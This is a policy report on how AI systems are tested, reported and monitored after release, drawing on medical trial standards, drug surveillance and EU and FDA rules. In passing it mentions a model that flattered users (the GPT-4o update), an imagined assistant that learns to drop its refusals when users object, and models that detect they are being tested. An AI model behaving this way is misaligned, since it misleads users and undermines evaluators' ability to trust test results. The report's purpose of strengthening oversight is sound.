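Participants discussed Dermosight, a tool for checking suspicious skin lesions, and its use for patients with darker skin, who are poorly represented in UK data. They supported, in principle, plans that allow retraining to close such gaps. The need for this retraining is one of the best arguments for advance approval, because a rule that makes every update expensive can leave a known fault in place. Participants could not settle whether data from other countries or synthetic images would be acceptable evidence that retraining had worked.

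### European rules on modified systems and models

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between planned and unplanned changes. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must go through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before they go on sale. Under Article 43(4), they need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

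Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles an American change control plan, but the article doesn't set out a testing protocol. A provider could describe the expected changes so broadly that almost any result would fit, so the protection depends on the limits that the provider writes down and the assessor accepts.

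The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on 1,800 examples, as Nikkumbh and colleagues did, would fall far below this. The threshold may be a practical way to assign legal duties, but it should not be used to decide whether earlier safety results still hold.

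The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to that question. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, though models released before the code can also qualify. The developer must then meet three main conditions:

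- It does not reasonably foresee materially different ways in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- It knows of no other difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

A developer that meets these conditions can skip some work, including the independent outside evaluations that the code otherwise expects for that risk. Assessing each risk separately helps because an update may leave a model's knowledge of chemistry unchanged while making it much better at hacking. The phrase "negligible margin of error" is the weak point because the code gives no number. Developers could read it as "no significant difference" and pass a riskier model on a small test, as the extremism scores show. It would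 be better to state a non-inferiority margin and the number of cases before testing.

The code also requires developers to update their risk reports when they have reason to think the earlier conclusion no longer holds. Triggers include further training, new tools, serious incidents and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests. If a developer's own change triggers the update, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. Developers must provide updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as for a model that has not changed. A regular deadline is useful because users and attackers can change even when the model does not.

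### Systems that learn while people use them

All these rules are easier to apply when the model stays fixed between updates. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) raises concerns about continual learning, in which a model's weights change as people use it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name, by contrast, looks up stored text, and its weights stay the same. The developer can delete a harmful memory from that stored text, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful behavior from a model's weights.

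The post describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Many people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason for their request, so the assistant gradually learns to give in to objections. No attacker has tampered with it and no developer has released an update, yet the original results from testing its refusals no longer describe its behavior. Testing it more often could create another problem if it also learns from the tests.

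In January 2026, the Oxford researchers thought large-scale continual learning in the leading models was still some way off. They suggest logging what a system learns and setting "drift bounds", limits on how far it may differ from the tested version before its developer must retest it.

It is difficult to choose what a drift bound should measure. Nikkumbh and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with two copies whose weights they had changed at random by the same amount. The rate of flagged Korean answers rose by 14.1 points in the fine-tuned model and hardly moved in the other two. A limit on the size of the weight change would not have distinguished between the three models. Drift bounds therefore need to include behaviour, with regular tests on a fixed set of cases that the system can't learn from. The Oxford researchers hope that tools for reading a model's internal workings could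 eventually provide an earlier warning, but say that such tools are not yet mature.

### When small changes add up

The strongest objection to advance approval is that a series of permitted changes can produce a system nobody would have approved as a whole. The Airlock participants agreed strongly that plans need to address this, but could not say when a device becomes a new one.

In the non-inferiority example, suppose the developer tests each update only against the version just before it. At first, when the error rate is 3 per cent, an update that raises it by a quarter of a percentage point has about a 57 per cent chance of passing. Twelve such updates would double the error rate to 6 per cent, even though each had passed its test.

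The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the version that went through the full assessment. An update that brings the total worsening to one point then has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing. American law applies a similar principle when a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one. The company may use only the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under a plan, so that one device's permitted changes don't become the starting point for another's.

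A fixed reference also has drawbacks. The developer has to keep the old version running, which may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn the underlying model. The test cases also become outdated. Eye2Gene, another product at the workshop, analyses eye scans to help identify inherited diseases, and its makers expect to add genes as science advances. A benchmark from its first release would contain no cases of the newly added diseases. Developers can keep the original cases to check for losses and add new ones for new functions, but a pass on the changed benchmark would not mean the same thing as a pass on the original.

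Comparing each version with the original still doesn't test every combination of changes that a plan permits. If a plan allows ten optional changes, a company could release any of 1,024 combinations. Changes that are harmless alone may be harmful together, as OpenAI suspected had happened with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Testing all the combinations is impractical, but the company needs to test only those it intends to release, each as a complete system. The FDA's guidance partly addresses this by asking companies to consider how changes affect one another and their combined effect.

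Small changes can also weaken human review. Better wording and layout might lead clinicians to check an AI summary less, even if its benchmark accuracy stays the same. The Airlock participants suggested watching for signs such as shorter review times, though reviews can also get faster as users gain experience.

The objection justifies limiting how long a plan lasts and how much it allows, but not banning such plans. If every correction required a full reassessment, companies would delay repairs or combine many changes into one large release, making the cause of a new fault harder to find. A plan could instead require a full reassessment after a fixed number of updates, after a set period or when the total worsening reaches a limit, whichever comes first. It should also state when the company must return to an earlier version. The participants warned that going back to working without AI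 may be unrealistic once a hospital has changed its staffing and routines around it.

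## What does medicine require a trial report to say?

Choosing a pass mark in advance does little good if the developer can leave out the tests that failed. Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. A drug company has strong reasons to publish only its good results. If it does, doctors who read only the published trials will think the drug works better than it does.

### Missing trials and switched outcomes

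Some of the clearest evidence comes from antidepressants, because researchers could compare what companies published with what they had told the FDA. Companies register trials with the FDA if they intend to use them as evidence for approval. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains that the FDA's files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal.

In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared these files with the published articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The table uses the counts in *Reporting bias in medical research*:

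| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the trials published in journals, 94 per cent (48 of 51) looked positive, compared with 51 per cent of those in the FDA's files. The drugs' average effect was also 32 per cent larger in the published articles than in the FDA's files. After correcting for this, the drugs still looked better than a placebo, but their benefit was about a quarter smaller than the articles had given doctors reason to believe.

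*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants and examined how negative trials came to look positive. Ten articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the trial's primary outcome, the main measure chosen beforehand, with a secondary one. Five more had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. Only ten of the 52 negative or questionable trials led to an article without either problem.

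Publication of negative trials may have improved, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Subtracting the older trials from the larger set suggests that 11 of the 16 negative trials of newer drugs reached a journal, compared with 14 of 36 for the older drugs.

Switching a trial's main outcome after seeing the results makes it easy to find a benefit that isn't there. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one appears to improve is 64 per cent, so a company that can switch will usually have something good to report.

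### What a complete report contains

Most leading medical journals expect researchers to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials that dates from 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the current version, which has 30 items. The items most relevant here also make sense for AI tests:

| Problem | What CONSORT 2025 requires | Equivalent for an AI test |
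|---|---|---|
| Trials that nobody hears about | The trial's registry, number and registration date | A dated entry naming the system and the planned test |
| Switched outcomes | Access to the protocol and analysis plan, and a list of important changes with reasons | The scoring rule and pass mark, fixed before the first run |
| Participants who disappear from the results | The number of people assigned, treated and analysed, with reasons for any losses | The number of cases collected, rejected, run and scored |
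| Harms that nobody looked for | How researchers defined and assessed harms, and all harms in each group | The failures testers looked for, how they looked, and all they found |
| Results applied to the wrong people | The settings, locations and eligibility rules, and the limits on generalising | The users, tasks, languages and supervision the test covered |

The participant flow diagram, a chart of how many people entered the trial and what happened to them, covers the third row. The invented program that sorts patients' messages agreed with the nurse on 940 of 1,000. Suppose the clinics had received 1,300 messages. Staff removed 200 beforehand because they were not in English, and the program crashed on another 100, which nobody scored. Because of the 200 exclusions, the claim applies only to messages in English. The 100 crashes are failures of the program, and counting them reduces its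 score from 94 to 85 per cent. A flow diagram would show both groups, which a report giving only "940 of 1,000" omits.

CONSORT 2025 has a new item that requires researchers to state whether they looked for harms systematically. A trial that asks every patient about side effects each week will find more of them than a trial that waits for complaints. Utah's prescription pilot mostly waited for complaints, so its lack of reported adverse events is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from regular follow-up calls.

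The 2010 version of CONSORT had a separate item on generalisability, or external validity. The new version makes it one of several topics under limitations. Careful researchers will still cover it, but someone in a hurry can now satisfy the item with a sentence about sample size. A report on an AI system leaving supervised testing should give generalisability its own heading, because the next user needs that information most.

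Some evidence suggests that the checklist improves reporting. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. CONSORT may not have caused the difference, since better journals may be more likely to endorse it. A completely reported trial can also still be bad research, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to score a trial's quality.

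Drug regulators receive a much longer document, the clinical study report. Its international format, ICH E3, dates from 1995 and includes the protocol with all its amendments, listings of individual patients' data, and a written account of each death and other serious adverse event. A regulator can therefore redo the company's analysis instead of trusting its summary. For an AI test, the equivalent would be the full logs and the grader's instructions as well as the scores.

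### Additions for AI systems

Four guidelines adapt these rules to medical AI:

- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as a test on stored scans. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, describe 18 new or modified items, including some on datasets and bias.
- DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the first small-scale use of a system in real care.
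- SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol for a randomised trial. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* lists its 15 extra items.
- CONSORT-AI covers the report of a randomised trial and has 14 extra items.

DECIDE-AI is the closest match to a supervised testing phase. It treats the clinicians who use the system as study participants, along with the patients. Researchers report how they chose and trained these users, how often the users agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice, and whether its advice changed their minds. Utah's pilot could not show how often the program changed doctors' minds, because the doctors did not have to record their own decision first.

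DECIDE-AI also allows developers to change the system during the study, provided they report when and why they made each change and how the results changed afterwards. This suits an early pilot, which is partly meant to find and fix faults. But if the system changes, an average over the whole pilot may not describe the performance of any one version. The guideline has no item on users' trust because there was no accepted way to measure it. This omission matters because misplaced trust makes reviewers stop checking.

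*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasons for each CONSORT-AI item. Four items matter most when a system leaves its trial.

Researchers name the version they tested and say whether earlier studies used the same one. If it changed during the trial, they explain what changed and why.

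**Input handling.** Researchers state the minimum requirements for the data, such as image resolution or file format, and what they did with inputs that didn't meet them. If the original report on the kidney model had listed JPEG files as a requirement, the Toronto team would have had an obvious reason to suspect the switch to PNG.

**Human interaction.** The report covers who chose or prepared the inputs, what training they had, and how people used the outputs to make decisions. It also covers any difference between how people were supposed to make those decisions and how they did.

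**Error analysis.** Researchers describe the system's errors and how they found them, or explain why they did not look for any. Liu and colleagues especially emphasize this because an AI system's errors can be hard to foresee and could be catastrophic at large scale.

CONSORT-AI does not cover systems that keep learning during use. They were discussed during its development but left out because there were no real examples in healthcare in 2020.

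### How far AI trials comply

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, checked 65 trials against the full checklist. The median trial complied with 90 per cent of the items, but only 20 per cent of trials complied with the item on the system's version.

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of trials published up to April 2026, but only against the 14 items that CONSORT-AI adds. Nearly all of them tested language models. The two reviews give very different figures for some items and almost the same for others:

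| Item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | 20% | 23% |
| Requirements for input data | 74% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing inputs | 63% | 0% |
| Human interaction in handling inputs | 97% | 34% |
| Error analysis | 77% | 36% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |

Much of the difference comes from scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it didn't apply to a trial. Ko and colleagues counted an item as met only if the report covered every part of it, and some items have many parts. When they gave partial credit, the figure for human interaction rose from 34 to 69 per cent. The figure for poor inputs rose only to 5 per cent, so strict scoring doesn't explain why it is so low. Poor reporting of versions is the firmest finding because it appears under both the lenient and the strict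 method.

Reviews of single fields also find gaps in reporting. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025), cited by Ko and colleagues, found that the trials it reviewed adequately reported 65 per cent of applicable items.

Some researchers may not know the rules. Only nine of the 74 reports on generative AI cited the CONSORT-AI checklist, and those nine fully reported 64 per cent of applicable items, compared with 47 per cent for the rest. Careful researchers are probably more likely to cite a checklist, so requiring CONSORT-AI might help less than these figures suggest.

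All 23 trial reports on systems for clinicians explained how the outputs contributed to decisions, but only 6 of the 38 on systems for laypeople did. Laypeople are the users who most need instructions, and Bean and colleagues found in an experiment with medical chatbots that a model can lose most of its accuracy when laypeople use it.

The checklist is also partly out of date. A report that says a trial used "GPT-4" only partly identifies the version, because OpenAI released several models under that name. The same model may also behave differently on a chat website than when researchers connect to it directly, because the website can add hidden instructions and tools. Ko and colleagues want reports to give the exact version, the date of use, the method of access, any other components, the system prompt and the settings. Only 27 per cent of the reports gave the system prompt, and no CONSORT-AI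 item requires it.

A model's settings can matter as much as the model itself. Ko and colleagues describe an experiment that ran four emergency medicine cases through GPT-4o many times while varying the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. When the model had the physical examination results, its leading diagnosis was right 100 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4 per cent at 1. Two hospitals could therefore run the same version on the same cases and get different error rates if they set different temperatures.

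The requirement on input handling also needs rewriting for chatbots, because researchers can't screen patients' questions before the trial as they can screen out blurred scans. They can still report whether people typed freely or filled in a form, which messages the software blocked, and what happened when a message was too vague to answer.

### Trials of what AI does for its users

Outside medicine, there is no settled standard. In May 2026, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposed five principles and 33 guidelines for trials that randomly give some people access to an AI system and measure how their performance changes. The guidelines do not cover benchmark tests.

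Several of the guidelines deal with problems that drug trials rarely have. People in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones, so researchers should monitor what participants actually use. Researchers should also keep the model version fixed. The control group should get the same interface with the AI switched off, so that a better screen layout doesn't look like a benefit of AI.

The proposal also has a standard form for stating a result, which names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. For the message-sorting program, such a claim might read: "Among 300 nurses sorting English messages, access to release 2.3 cut the time per message by an estimated 12 seconds (interval 5 to 19) over four weeks, compared with sorting alone." The claim would end by saying that applying the result to other nurses, languages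 or releases needs more evidence. A claim that doesn't fit this form probably goes beyond what the trial tested.

The most demanding guideline sets the threshold for statistical significance at p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects, to reduce false findings in a young field. The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 standard deviations at the lower end. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size, researchers would need about 175 people in each group at the usual threshold and 296 at the stricter one. The median trial in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants. With 50 in each group, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more at the stricter threshold.

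That burden is reasonable for a claim that will shape policy, but applying the same threshold to signs of harm would be a mistake. If the people running a pilot wait for p < 0.005 before acting on a rise in serious errors, they will act too late. The proposal is also untested by its own account, and nobody has yet shown that following it makes trials more reliable.

### What registration would fix in AI testing

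A drug is the same substance before and after approval, but a developer can change a model the week after its trial ends, so results for models go out of date sooner. The duty to state a trial's limits therefore matters more for a model than for a drug, because a reader can tell whether a result is out of date only if the report names the version tested and the conditions of the test.

The volume of testing is a bigger difference. A drug company runs a few large trials, while an AI developer may run automated tests every day during training. Registering all of them would make the important ones hard to find. It would make more sense for developers to register only the tests that will support a release decision or a public claim, and to report how many similar tests they ran beforehand. The FDA's files worked roughly this way, since companies had to register the trials they meant to rely on.

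Developers sometimes need to keep their tests secret, because published questions may end up in the next model's training data and published attacks help attackers. A developer could instead leave the test with a regulator, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the test. Red-teamers can't list their attacks in advance, because each one depends on the model's last reply. But they can register how many hours they will spend, what will count as success, and a promise to report every success.

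If Meta had registered its 27 private Llama 4 variants, readers would have known how many attempts lay behind the published score. OpenAI set a good example with GPT-5.4 by registering its forecasts before the release. They turned out no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Without the registration, OpenAI could easily have reported only the improved forecasts from April.

Registering a test doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. OpenAI could have registered the A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update, with thumbs-up ratings as the main outcome, and the update would have passed. Registration also doesn't correct for unrepresentative users, a grader that misses failures, or a model that detects that it is being tested.

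Registration doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes unless somebody compares the report with the plan. The antidepressant companies had registered their trials with the FDA but still changed the outcomes in their articles. They could do this because the plans were in the regulator's files and the articles were in the journals. The 2026 principles deal with this by giving more weight to studies where an independent party has checked that the researchers did what they registered. Outsiders would struggle to make that check for most AI trials, because only 31 per cent of those that Martindale and colleagues reviewed met the item on where to find the full protocol.

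## What does surveillance after release find that trials miss?

Even a trial report that follows every reporting rule covers only the people in the trial, and only for the length of the trial. Medicine therefore also relies on post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of data on a product's safety and performance after release.

### Why approval trials miss harms

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 3,000 people if a million take it. The FDA can also grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* found a median of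 164 patients in the main trials for each use approved this way. Even if all 164 took the drug and none had the reaction, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 55.

Trials also tend to leave out people who are frail, pregnant or taking several other medicines, although these people may be the most likely to react badly. Trial staff examine patients often and can stop the drug at the first bad blood test. Once the drug is on sale, a patient may take it for months without being examined.

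Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years, to measure how often safety problems emerged after approval. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32 per cent had at least one such safety event. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. According to Fricker, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, far longer than most approval trials.

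Only three drugs were withdrawn, and the others with safety events usually stayed on sale with more information about their risks. The remaining 68 per cent may also have had unknown harms, because the count includes only problems that someone noticed and the FDA acted on.

The newer *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found a much higher rate of later safety actions, 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69 per cent), but it included any new warning on the label. Downing and colleagues counted only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, and by that measure the figure is at most 12 drugs (23 per cent).

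### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had developed it to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 Merck published a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with one of these, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4 per cent of the people taking it had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether that was true.

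APPROVe, a trial Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps from returning, settled the question. In it, 2,586 people took either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients for each year of follow-up. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004.

At those rates, a million people taking Vioxx for a year would suffer about 7,200 extra events. But in a six-month trial with 500 people in each group, you would expect only about four events on Vioxx and two on the placebo, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Individual doctors were also unlikely to notice the problem, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, though they would have noticed a strange and rare illness more easily.

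More surveillance might have shortened the delay, but the VIGOR trial had already produced a warning four years before the withdrawal. No one had agreed on how many heart attacks would be too many, or on what Merck would do if that many occurred.

### Voluntary reports, health records and follow-up studies

The cheapest form of surveillance is to let doctors and patients report suspected harms. Reports can cover every product on the market and are good at revealing unusual reactions that begin soon after someone takes a drug. They measure rates poorly because they don't show how many people took the drug, and many harms go unreported. A hundred reports could represent 1,000 injuries if people report one in ten, or 10,000 if they report one in a hundred. The number of reports can also rise after a news story even though the drug is no more dangerous than before. The FDA's database for medical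 devices, MAUDE, has similar problems, though the law requires manufacturers to report to it.

Active monitoring starts from everyone who received the product. After the outcry over Vioxx, a 2007 law required the FDA to build a national system that uses healthcare data to identify risks, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*. With such data, analysts can compare heart attacks among people taking one painkiller with those among similar people taking another. They know how many people took each drug, and they don't need a doctor to suspect that it caused harm. However, doctors may give the newer drug to sicker patients, which would make it look more dangerous, and analysts can correct only for differences that the records contain.

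An AI equivalent of Sentinel would need records of which program and version contributed to each decision. Without them, analysts couldn't separate patients whose care involved the program from those whose care didn't.

Follow-up studies can provide the strongest evidence, because researchers can again assign people to treatments at random. For accelerated approvals, the median follow-up trial had 520 patients, about three times as many as the trials before approval. But companies often finish late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* examined 100 required trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021 and found that 54 were late, even though the median time allowed was 3.5 years. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of 110 drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 had no required or agreed follow-up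 clinical study.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared against the agency's list of recalls. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 per cent, had been recalled, with 182 recalls between them. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). That route does not require companies to test a device on patients in advance.

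Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. This fits the idea that better testing would have found the faults behind early recalls, but there are other possible explanations. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices and had 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more units in use, and so more customers to notice faults.

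Recalls are an imperfect measure of AI failure too. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls, but others involved physical or biochemical hazards that may have been unrelated to the AI. The count also omits faults that a company fixed in a software update without calling it a recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), a later study, makes the link between missing validation and recalls less certain. It followed 903 devices, of which companies recalled 43. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall (the rate of recalls over time). But the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data fit a slightly lower hazard as well as a much higher one. Neither study can identify devices that a company tested without publishing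 the results.

Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the hazard of recall, though the interval (0.97 to 10.71) just includes no difference. If the link is real, better tests on stored scans would not remove it, because those tests don't include the people who will use the device.

American policy has changed only modestly. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on the data and documents that makers of AI devices should provide to show that their devices are safe and effective (Healthcare Brew, 2025). Like those in the agency's guidance on change control plans, its recommendations are not binding. By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, according to TechTarget. The health department told Healthcare Brew that it could not confirm the recall study's numbers, although Lee and colleagues had taken them from the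 FDA's own public databases.

### Changes that don't look like incidents

A recall or an incident report requires somebody to notice that something went wrong. Britain's new rules put more emphasis on continuous monitoring, but the MHRA found through its AI Airlock that surveillance requirements are still based on the assumption that changes in performance are "discrete and detectable". Some AI systems change gradually. Suppose a supplier updates the model behind a note-taking program, and the program begins to omit 3 per cent of patients' allergies instead of 2 per cent. It now makes 50 per cent more of these errors, but each omission looks like the ones it made before, so nobody files a report.

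The MHRA says it is unclear which aspects of an AI system's behaviour companies should monitor, how often, and what counts as a meaningful change. It advises companies to plan the monitoring before release, alongside the tests. They should identify which assumptions about users, data and the clinical setting might fail, then specify how they will check each one. For the note-taking program, this could mean comparing a random sample of notes with recordings every month, even if no one has complained.

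### European duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of surveillance for high-risk systems. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, based on a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

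*Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation into the cause, because investigators need the version that failed. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own reporting system.

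The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report serious incidents as an early warning system. Reporting should work reasonably well for dramatic failures, but it is less suited to harms like those of Vioxx, where no single case has an obvious cause. Finding those harms depends heavily on the data that companies collect under Article 72.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026, so Digital Policy Alert lists both duties as already applicable to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so it is doubtful how much the two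 articles can require until those rules apply.

The new regulation also limits which systems the duties will cover. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A hiring program first sold in 2026 and never significantly changed might therefore never come under either duty, even if its performance declined because applicants had changed.

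Guidance is also late. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. Its guidance on serious incidents was due by August 2025, but it released only a draft that September. It had still not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the new dates in summer 2026.

General-purpose models with the greatest potential for harm have separate incident-reporting rules, for which the Commission published a template in November 2025. The scope of those rules is also disputed. In September 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questioned whether the Act had required a report that OpenAI submitted. The following month, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that an incident involving OpenAI and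 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future ones may not be. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). As long as companies disagree about what they must report, a company may have more reports just because it is more willing to file them.

### Setting the alarm from test results

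Surveillance counts are hard to interpret unless someone has said what to expect. Suppose tests predict that a program will fail 5 times in 100,000 uses, and the first 100,000 uses bring 15 failures. If the prediction is right and failures are independent, the chance of exactly k failures follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e⁻⁵ × 5ᵏ / k!

Adding the chances for 15 or more gives 0.00023, so luck alone would produce such a result about 2 times in 10,000. The developer should assume that the prediction was wrong or that something has changed, and investigate.

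The developer can use the same formula before release to choose how many failures will trigger an investigation. The table shows how two possible alarms would perform over 100,000 uses.

| True failures per 100,000 uses | Chance of an alarm set at 11 failures | Chance of an alarm set at 15 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5, as predicted | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 42% | 8% |
| 15 | 88% | 53% |

The lower alarm catches more real problems but also goes off falsely more often. With 100,000 uses a week and weekly checks, an alarm set at 11 failures has about an even chance of going off falsely at least once a year, compared with about 1 per cent for an alarm set at 15. The developer could keep the higher alarm for sudden jumps and add a slower check for smaller changes. For example, an alarm set at 70 failures over a million uses would go off falsely less than 1 per cent of the time and would almost certainly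 catch a doubling of the failure rate.

These figures treat the prediction as exact, which it never is. If it came from 5 failures in 100,000 test cases, the true rate could easily be higher than 5 per 100,000. If the rates in testing and use were equal, the chance that 15 or more of the 20 total failures would occur in use would be about 2 per cent. That is about 100 times as high as the chance calculated from an exact prediction. The 15 failures still justify an investigation, but perhaps not an immediate withdrawal.

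The developer also has to count failures the same way before and after release. Suppose testers examined every output, but surveillance relies on complaints, and users report only one failure in ten. A program that fails 15 times in 100,000 uses will produce one or two complaints. Anyone comparing that count with the predicted 5 failures would conclude that the program was doing better than expected.

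With enough use, even trivial changes will set off a purely statistical alarm. If the program is used 100 million times, the predicted number of failures is 5,000, and 5,250 would be about as unlikely as 15 in the first example. MHRA therefore advises companies to choose thresholds that are statistically detectable and clinically meaningful. It also suggests comparing a system with current practice. Some of its experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they couldn't guarantee that standard in their own notes.

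### Recording the forecast before release

A developer that didn't forecast the program's failure rate before release may use the first month's rate as its baseline. If the program fails 15 times per 100,000 uses that month, the developer will be alerted only if the rate gets worse. Had the developer recorded a lower forecast before release, the same 15 failures would be a warning. A recorded forecast also makes it harder to raise the alert threshold after seeing the count, much as registering a trial makes it harder to switch outcomes.

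A wrong forecast is evidence about the tests as well as the product, as OpenAI found with its deployment simulation for GPT-5.4. If a test underestimates a common failure by a factor of three, its users should also put less trust in its estimates of failures too rare for surveillance to measure.

After weak testing, surveillance has to find more failures before they contradict the test record. The clinic's 250 clean cases, for example, allowed for up to 1,200 failures in 100,000 uses, so even 1,000 failures would give the developer no statistical reason to act. More surveillance can measure the failure rate precisely, but it can't show whether anyone had agreed to accept that rate.

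### Harms that surveillance finds too late

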